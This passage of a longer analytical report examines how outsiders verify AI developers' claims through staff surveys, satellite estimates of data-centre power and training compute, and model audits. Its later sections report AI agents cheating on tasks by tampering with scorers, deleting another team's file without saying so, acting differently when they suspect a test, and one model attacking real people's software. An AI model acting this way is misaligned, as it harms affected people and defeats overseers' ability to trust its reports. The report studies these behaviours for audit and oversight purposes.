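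The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer. In the opening, the company told employees it would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommends neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. Four changed to the reassuring answer and the fifth never answered the question directly, so the share giving a worrying answer fell from 31% to close to zero. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it read only summaries of the conversations. Some of the five may have misread the question, but employees who answered "unlikely" may have misread it too. Nobody asked them, and checking only the worrying answers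 will make almost any survey more reassuring.

Anthropic's later surveys were bigger. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees how much the model Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was four times. The Decoder (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it does not help if most people misjudge their own productivity. In METR's first programming study, participants overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points.

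METR collected survey responses from 349 technical workers in early 2026. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, compared with a much higher share of its own staff and their contacts. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier study, or they may have given it too much weight. The overall medians could change considerably if the other 98% of the people emailed replied.

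### Applying the corrections to former employees

An outside investigator would do very well to get sixty interviews. With only nine, three from each department of the invented developer, the weighted estimate would move by 17 percentage points if a single product employee changed her answer. A percentage is the wrong way to report such a sample, because readers learn more about the evidence from "three of the nine people we interviewed" than from "33%".

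If nobody has left a team, the formula divides by zero, and no choice of weights can make up for the missing people. Suppose the investigator had interviewed nobody from the product department. The other two departments would contribute 24 percentage points to the estimate for all staff, and the 500 product staff could add anywhere from 0 to 50 more, so the estimate would be a range from 24% to 74%. The investigator couldn't safely narrow it by assuming that product staff resemble researchers, because a team without departures may be unusually happy, well paid or afraid.

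Weighting also requires the size of each department. North Korea gave the UN a census in 2008, but developers seldom publish a breakdown of their staff. An investigator can build one from public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, but a title like "member of technical staff" could belong to almost any team, and people who work on security may have no profile at all. These errors change the estimate. If the invented developer really has 200 safety staff and 400 product staff, the same interviews give 36% instead of 29%. People missing from the list are also harder to contact, so the interviews will tend to miss them too.

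The hardest problem is that opinions about safety can themselves cause departures. Suppose 20 people on a safety team of 100 think the company is reckless. Half of those 20 resign, along with four of the other 80. The investigator interviews all 14 leavers and finds that ten of them, or 71%, call the company reckless, although only 20% of the original team thought so. Weighting by department doesn't help, because everyone comes from the same one. To correct the figure, the investigator would need to know how likely each group was to resign, and finding that out would require asking the people who stayed.

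Some people leave for reasons that have little to do with their opinions about safety, such as a contract ending, a visa expiring or a partner getting a job in another city. Their views should be closer to those of the people who stayed, so an investigator who records why each person left can compare this group with people who left over safety concerns. If people who moved for family reasons also say that tests were cut short, resentment is a less likely explanation for the claim.

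An auditor with access to the company can do better by drawing names at random from the payroll. The sample then no longer favors people who have left or who are easy to find, although some employees will still refuse to talk. The auditor should publish how many refused and from which departments. The roughly 15 Anthropic employees METR interviewed for its acceleration assessment could tell it a lot about how research at the company works, but a group that small could not show how common a view was among thousands of staff.

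### When one witness is enough

Weighting helps estimate how common something is, but it doesn't help establish whether a particular secret decision took place. Suppose one of the thirty safety employees says she was in the room when the chief executive overruled a decision to delay a release. In the weighted results she represents 3.3 people out of 1,000, but that has no bearing on whether she is telling the truth.

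Even if none of the other 59 interviewees has heard of the meeting, that is weak evidence against her. If only five of the 1,000 staff knew about it, a random sample of 60 would miss all five about 73% of the time. Silence counts against a claim only when it comes from people who would have known if the claim were true. If the other four people at the meeting all deny her account, the investigator has a real conflict to resolve.

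Her being unrepresentative also matters much less, because an atypical person can still have been at the meeting in question. Kokotajlo was not a typical OpenAI employee, but Microsoft eventually confirmed his claim about the test in India. A random sample of OpenAI's staff might well have included nobody who knew about the test.

Investigators looking for a hidden decision should therefore identify the people who attended the meeting, took the minutes or had to carry out the decision, and approach them first instead of sampling the staff evenly.

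## Satellite images and other measurements from a distance

A satellite can photograph a village whether or not anyone has escaped from it, so images don't depend on who leaves and who agrees to talk. Archived images also let investigators look back at dates before anyone suspected a crime. But an image taken from hundreds of kilometres up shows roofs, roads and smoke, and an analyst has to infer from those what people did.

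Human rights investigators have had satellite images since the 1990s. The first came from American intelligence and showed suspected mass graves at Srebrenica and in Kosovo (Brunner, *Der Nachweis von Verletzungen der Menschenrechte durch Satellitenbilder*, 2021). Commercial images followed in 2000, when The New York Times printed some that showed thousands of ruined buildings in Grozny, the Chechen capital. UN missions now use satellite images often. *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve mission reports that drew on digital evidence, seven of which used satellite images. The North Korea commission counted images from reliable sources as first-hand evidence, like eyewitness testimony.

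### How an image becomes a finding

Suppose a refugee says that soldiers burned her village on 27 August. An analyst counts the houses in an earlier satellite image, the baseline, and checks whether they are still there in a later one. If the houses are intact on 20 August and gone on 16 September, they disappeared between those dates. The images are consistent with the refugee's account, but equally consistent with a fire on 10 September. To narrow the interval, the analyst can look for images from other satellites or use sensors that detect the heat of a large fire.

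The analyst also has to work out what destroyed the houses by looking for a signature, a visible pattern learned from places where the cause is already known. Fire often leaves ash, scorched trees and walls without roofs. A bulldozer leaves scraped earth, and a shell leaves a crater. The analyst then compares this conclusion with testimony, preferably from witnesses who described the attack before they saw any images.

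UNOSAT, the UN's satellite programme, did this kind of work on Gaza after Israel's military operation of 2008–09. Within days of the Israeli withdrawal it had listed more than 3,800 damaged places, including 2,700 buildings, 187 greenhouses and 930 craters. Its analysts attributed the damage to air strikes, artillery, tanks and bulldozers, based on the traces each left and where Israeli troops and vehicles had been. A UN mission led by Richard Goldstone, a former South African judge, used the images to check what families said about particular attacks.

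A US law restricted the sale of sharp images of Israel and the Palestinian territories, so companies had to reduce the resolution of the Gaza images to a quarter of the original. Brunner writes that this made the analysis less accurate and less convincing.

### Burned villages in Myanmar

The UN mission on Myanmar used satellite images to measure the destruction that Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh had described. Its 2018 report counted at least 392 partly or totally destroyed villages in northern Rakhine State, about 40% of all settlements there. Those villages contained at least 37,700 destroyed structures. Roughly 80% burned in the first three weeks of the army's operation, which began on 25 August 2017. Interviews alone could not have produced these totals, because each refugee had seen only a few villages.

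The government said that its "clearance operations" had ended on 5 September, but the images also showed that many of the villages burned after that date.

The images were less decisive about who set the fires. Rohingya settlements had burned while neighbouring villages of ethnic Rakhine, who are mostly Buddhist, stood intact. This pattern makes accidental fires very unlikely. But the government claimed that Rohingya militants and villagers had burned Rohingya homes, which would have looked much the same in the images. To reject the government's account, the mission needed testimony from the many witnesses who had watched soldiers set the fires.

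The authorities later cleared some of the burned land. Human Rights Watch reported in February 2018 that they had bulldozed at least 55 villages, destroying evidence that investigators might have examined on the ground. The earlier satellite images were still in commercial archives, where the authorities could not delete them.

### Prison camps in North Korea

A prison is harder to recognise in satellite images than a burned house. From above, a North Korean political prison camp looks like a valley with mines, fields and rows of housing, as does much of the country. Fences and guard posts help identify a camp, but the commission needed witnesses to explain what the buildings were for. It combined images and testimony to establish that four camps existed (numbers 14, 15, 16 and 25). It published seven images of them, including two of Camp 16 taken two years apart, so that readers could look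 for changes themselves.

Analysts who know what a confirmed camp looks like can search for others, but the results are less certain. In 2013 Amnesty International published an analysis of a valley next to Camp 14, where North Korea had built about 20 kilometres of new perimeter with controlled entrances and probable guard towers. Amnesty had expected to find a new camp, but ordinary villagers also seemed to live inside the perimeter, and without a witness Amnesty could not tell whether the residents were prisoners.

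In 2012 and 2013, analysts saw in satellite images of Camp 22, near the Chinese border, that guard posts had disappeared while farming and mining continued, which suggested that the camp had closed. The images could not show whether the government had moved, released or killed the thousands of prisoners held there.

### What images miss

Some of the limits are technical. Ordinary satellite cameras can't see through cloud or thick foliage, or at night. Radar can, but Brunner notes that most people who can interpret it work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. High-resolution satellites mainly photograph places of commercial, political or humanitarian interest, so an event in a remote area may go unnoticed for a long time. Analysts can also see what they expect to see, or disagree about the same image.

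The North Korea commission thought that sharper images held by technically advanced states would almost certainly have revealed more. But no satellite image would have shown what happened in a cell, why a guard did it or who gave the order. The Myanmar mission named senior generals it wanted prosecutors to investigate, and it had to build that case from testimony and what it knew about the army's chain of command.

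### Gases from nuclear work

Investigators can sometimes learn about indoor activity from what leaves the building. A plant that extracts plutonium for a bomb chops up and dissolves used reactor fuel, which releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas. The gas is difficult to trap because it hardly reacts with anything, and half of it remains after almost eleven years. During the Cold War, American analysts estimated Soviet plutonium production by measuring the krypton-85 in the atmosphere and subtracting what they knew other countries had released. Any error in the figures for other countries therefore caused an error in the Soviet estimate.

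Nuclear explosions also produce radioactive xenon, which scientists look for in air samples at monitoring stations around the world. Seismometers recorded North Korea's test of February 2013 within minutes. The station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected the xenon 55 days later. Different forms of xenon decay at different speeds, and the proportions in the sample fitted a nuclear explosion on the date of the test. Scientists found no xenon they could link to North Korea's 2009 test, although the seismic signal was clear. Finding the gas is therefore strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, but failing to find it is only weak evidence against one.

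How well the method works also depends on the technology. Enriching uranium in centrifuges, another route to a bomb, releases very little that a distant station could detect.

### Estimating the size of a data centre

Training an AI model produces no distinctive gas, but the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to leave the building. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of large AI data centres, notes in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the chillers removing this heat are hard to hide. Like human rights investigators, its analysts compare images from different dates and rely on signatures, such as chillers, though Epoch AI does not draw this comparison itself.

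Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three visible features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, rows of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts also learn what each company's buildings look like. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

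To estimate a site's power, analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products gives the capacity of each unit. Then:

power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit document, converts to almost exactly the same figure. Data centres usually need air-quality permits because their diesel generators pollute, and these permits often list the number and size of the generators. However, permits show what a company planned, which can change.

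Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing the site's power by the power used by each chip and its supporting equipment. If it does not know which chips the site contains, it uses chip sales to assume a mix based on what the owner acquired about three months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of computing equipment. The site's chips are equivalent to about 199,000 Nvidia H100s, widely used AI chips that serve as a common unit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre and puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

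### How far off the estimates may be

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that range is about 170 to 330 megawatts. Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had used those same comparisons to adjust the model, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a new site.

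Misreading the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Analysts first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The mistake was easy to catch because the estimate was so high, but a smaller one could have passed unnoticed. Standard Amazon buildings pose the opposite problem because they can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

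Having several kinds of evidence about the same site helps a lot. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, based on sources including company statements, chip counts and cooling equipment. The estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Outside estimators can still disagree. *Data Centers 2026* points out that Epoch AI expects Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Outsiders will struggle to find out why. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies rather than publishing it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that even Epoch AI, which publishes its method, does not explain in detail how to interpret the images.

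Some sites also remain undiscovered. Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI thinks many of the missing sites are smaller than 100 megawatts.

### From chips to a training run

Regulators often classify models by how many arithmetic operations went into their training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, as Kumar and Manning explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). An analyst who knows the size of a site can estimate how many operations it could perform:

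operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The calculation includes the "share of peak" because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For example, a site with 100 megawatts for computing would hold about 71,000 chips if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including the supporting equipment. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that for 90 days, the site performs about 2.2 × 10^26 operations.

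A developer that used the whole site for one model could therefore have trained it with 2.2 × 10^26 operations. If the training run used only a tenth of the site and the other chips were used to answer customers' questions, the figure is 2.2 × 10^25. The fans and substations look the same in both cases, so the image gives only an upper limit on the operations used in training.

The ceiling depends on the assumptions. Chips of this kind can do about twice as many operations per second with less precise, 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use. That raises the ceiling to 4.4 × 10^26 operations. If the site also has 1.4 times the estimated power, the ceiling is about 6 × 10^26, and a longer run or a second site would raise it further. An analyst who wants to show that a developer could not have trained a model above some limit should use the generous assumptions.

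An upper limit on computation at the largest sites is very weak evidence about any one model. If Epoch AI's estimate for the Omaha site is right, and the chips there run at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about a week. In three months it could train one very large model or a dozen smaller ones.

Spending figures have the same weakness. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations on the chips in the example above would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that sum.

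### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed how much computing its models had needed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on how the models improved during the first stage of training. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

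*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, includes a revised outside estimate. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 operations, or roughly 50,000 H100 chips' worth of computing. After the announcement he lowered this to about 25,000 chips' worth. He had based his guess partly on the models' price and Anthropic's likely profit margins, so his revision isn't evidence against the satellite method. A site can be as large as the images suggest even if the developer uses little of it for any one training run.

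Nesov also noticed that Anthropic had said "most". Its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26.

The correction came from the developer itself, and not for the first time. Willison (2025) records that after an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet was published, Anthropic told its author that training the model had taken fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Outsiders might not have found either error even after years of studying images of data centres.

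Anthropic has some interest in the public believing its figures because they make its researchers look efficient. But McCandlish said that disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. He also said that Anthropic had recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold to 10^25, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Both points make the statement more credible than ordinary self-praise. METR saw data on computing power during its assessment of Anthropic, so an auditor with similar access could check the figures.

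### Verifying an agreement from a distance

Several proposals for international limits on AI would rely partly on remote observation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists remote sensing and energy monitoring among the methods that need little or no access to the country under suspicion. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, they also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal missiles from them. An agreement on AI could similarly forbid operators from hiding cooling equipment.

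The difficulty is that a run large enough to matter may fit in a fairly small building. Under the same assumptions as the 100-megawatt example, a 90-day training run would need:

| Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

Satellites could probably find a new 450-megawatt site. A 45-megawatt site is in the size range where Epoch AI thinks its coverage is weak, and a 4.5-megawatt site could look like an ordinary commercial building. A developer could also split a run of 10^26 operations across ten such buildings, though slow connections between them would make the run somewhat less efficient.

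Counting chips as they leave the factory might reveal dispersed sites that images miss, because few companies make the most advanced chips. But the margin for error is small. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The 32,000 chips in the table are less than 2% of that.

Rented computing makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative", and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic rents some of its computing from Google. Watching only the leading developers would not be enough, because together they probably use under half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and others could rent much of the rest.

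The most serious objection may be that better algorithms lower the amount of computing a dangerous model needs. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which proposed that developers share their algorithms publicly. The plan's safety depended on governments monitoring every cluster of chips big enough to exploit those algorithms. If frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, many more clusters are big enough. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, and that a pause in AI development therefore could not last as long.

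Nesov was less pessimistic. He reasoned that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 operations to match it. By the figures in the table, that would take 45 megawatts for three months, which is hard to conceal completely. His argument is sound for today's methods, but another threefold improvement would reduce the power needed to 15 megawatts. An agreement based on images would need to lower its threshold regularly, and each reduction would make violations harder to see.

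### Checking a developer's claims against the images

Satellite images work best for checking claims about scale and expansion. If a developer promises to stop building data centres, anyone can buy images and look for new roofs. Epoch AI could see that work on the second phase of Fairwater had paused in January 2025. A promise to slow down research is harder to check this way, because a developer can move chips from serving customers to training models without changing anything outdoors.

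For that reason, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose verifying a slowdown from company records. Each developer would log the purpose and chip-hours of every job on its chips and publish the totals. In their example, a slowdown cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic has started to publish figures on how it allocates its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

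Satellite images could help auditors check whether such logs are complete. A site estimated to hold 71,000 chips would have about 153 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the developer's logs account for only 100 million, the auditor can ask about the rest. The missing hours might reflect idle or broken chips, another company's work or a training run that the developer left out. The chip estimate would have to be fairly accurate, since an error of 40% could produce a gap that large on its own.

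Images would not reveal a computing job logged under a false purpose. They also would not show whether the developer had tested a model for dangerous abilities before using it, because skipping those tests has no visible effect on the building. An auditor has to examine the model itself or the company's records to find that out.

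## Testing the models that the public can use

Someone who doubts a published test of a commercial AI model can open an account and run a similar test the same day, whereas an investigator who doubts a refugee's description of a prison has to find another refugee. The developer does not choose the questions or see a draft of the findings, and it cannot redact the answers. It can close the tester's account, since many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get harmful material out of a model, but it would struggle to stop every tester.

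### Counting how often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026, shows how much outsiders can measure. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

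The cheating benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Gaps this large on the same tasks are good evidence that the models differ, at least on tasks of this kind. The rates are harder to interpret. Each score is an average over scenarios, so 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two and never in the other 23. The rates also depend on which scenarios are chosen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but in about 10% on another outside benchmark.

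Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how it graded a particular run. Grading is easy to get wrong. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the marks looked like mistakes. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code.

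The tracker also measures how often safeguards fail when people try to get help with chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made fifty would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 0.51). This is useful for the public to know, and finding it out requires no special access from the developer.

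### What a customer cannot reach

Customers cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally, which METR could do when four companies gave it access. They also cannot remove a public model's safeguards. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter. A tester cannot tell from the refusal alone what the model could do for someone who stole its weights.

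For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested both models after disabling their cyber safeguards. AISI built a practice company network without deliberately planting a way in, and both models broke in. It warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on, as they are for the public. A customer running the same test would learn about the safeguards but perhaps very little about the models' underlying ability.

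Outsiders also cannot examine a model's training history. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and monitoring of the company's internal use among its methods, and an outsider with an account can do neither. If a model learned to cheat in training and OpenAI trained the habit away, a customer would see only the resulting model and could not tell whether the habit was gone or just rarer in the situations that OpenAI checked.

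### The 2024 argument for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that sending inputs and reading outputs is too limited for a serious audit. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They will tend to miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

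An auditor with white-box access can compute the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use them to search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether a dangerous ability comes back, since safety training may have suppressed the ability without removing it.

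Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Google, however, had claimed when lobbying the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" for verifying an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs.

Developers worry that deep access would let someone steal the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy it. This addresses much of the worry, though an analysis can still reveal trade secrets.

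Their case rests mainly on which techniques each kind of access allows. It doesn't establish how much better an actual audit gets, or whether an auditor with only black-box access could compensate by asking more questions.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to answer both questions by experiment. They set up three audit tasks with known answers, then varied what the auditor had to work with. In each task the auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to produce the audit's verdict from whatever information about the model it was given. They measured the auditor's compute by the size of the probe.

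| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must find out | The gap between two groups in the model's average prediction | Whether the reported answer really came from the input in question | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Least access | The prediction | The prediction | The text of the reply |
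| Added step by step | Raw score, then three internal layers | Raw score, then three internal layers | Word probabilities, then six internal layers |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier here is a program that sorts inputs into two classes, such as applicants to accept or reject. Its internal layers are successive stages of calculation between input and output. Goyal and colleagues gave access to these layers starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination of access level, number of queries and probe size 64 times.

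Access to the inside of the model hardly helped measure fairness, reducing the average error in the estimated gap by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. A bigger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large.

To manipulate its answers, the simulated developer took each input, looked for a similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence, and reported the model's answer for the similar input instead. Goyal and colleagues scored how well the probe detected this by the chance that it would rank a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the score stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor made and however big the probe was.

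On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 and the layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the real input that later layers lose. These gains bring the score to only about 0.69, so an auditor with average resources and full access would still have made many mistakes. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

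In the lie-detection task, the language models labeled statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not those instructions. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts.

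| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for the missing layer. How well transcripts could replace the layer also depended on the model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. A regulator who used Gemma to decide how much access auditors need would have required too little for Mistral.

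The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure changed the answer it had given in neutral conditions, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. More training data usually made the detectors slightly worse on new kinds of lies, and deeper access sometimes did too, plausibly because the probe learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

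These experiments probably overstate an auditor's performance in one way. The charts from which Goyal and colleagues read off the trade-offs show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, whereas a real auditor gets one attempt and doesn't have the correct answers. The results may also be too pessimistic in another way, since a better detector might do more with the same resources. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, so their results are weak evidence about models like Gemini or Claude. The differences between the tasks are more informative.

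### When more questions can replace access

Asking a model more questions helps when its outputs already contain the answer and the only problem is noise. For example, a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of outputs. If a model outputs "yes" about half the time and the auditor divides n questions equally between two groups, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points with 100 questions and 1 point with 10,000. A customer with a modest budget can therefore measure the gap about as well as an auditor with internal access.

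An auditor cannot replace access with questions if an honest and a dishonest developer would return equally plausible outputs. Unless the auditor can learn the classifier well enough to predict its answers, they cannot tell when a yes was computed from the wrong input, no matter how many answers they collect.

Rare failures are harder to assess because they appear in the outputs but may take too long to find. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 random tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a product that answers 100 million questions a day could fail 100,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble what customers ask. Gradients can greatly reduce this effort by letting the auditor search for failures directly instead of waiting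 for one to occur.

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way for an auditor as for anyone else.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, has become much more common. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, earlier Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test in 1% to 3% of behavioural audits, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15%. The most recent figure is from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that in AISI's tests a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

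That number is alarming, but interpreting it also requires knowing how often the model suspects a test during real work. If the model suspects one 96% of the time in both settings, it cannot tell them apart, and its suspicions would not make the test results misleading. The results could be misleading if the two rates differ and the model behaves differently when it is suspicious.

Better tests can reduce the difference. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated working environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real use. That was in April, before Mythos 5.2 existed, and the same simulation might not fool a newer model. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts by two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, to sabotage safety research, but it said it could not rule out that they behaved differently because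 they knew they were being evaluated.

A customer can test part of this from outside. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, then added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

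A customer can make a model suspect that a task isn't real much more easily than they can remove that suspicion. Fable 5.2 may already have been suspicious in some of the runs without the extra line. If so, 34% underestimates how often it would cheat on a similar task that it believed was real.

Anthropic's investigators looked for awareness of being tested in Mythos 5.2 by applying interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal representations, to transcripts from an automated audit. They found signs that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did not estimate the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because without the direction a reader cannot tell whether to think better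 or worse of the model than the audit suggests.

A model may behave worse if it thinks that nothing is real, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

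### Questioning the witness without the minder

Testers can run copies of a model in the same situation, with no memory of earlier runs, and change only whether the model treats the situation as a test. An investigator who interviews a prisoner in front of a minder cannot make this comparison. A second interview in private would not show what the prisoner would have said without the minder the first time, because the prisoner would remember the first interview.

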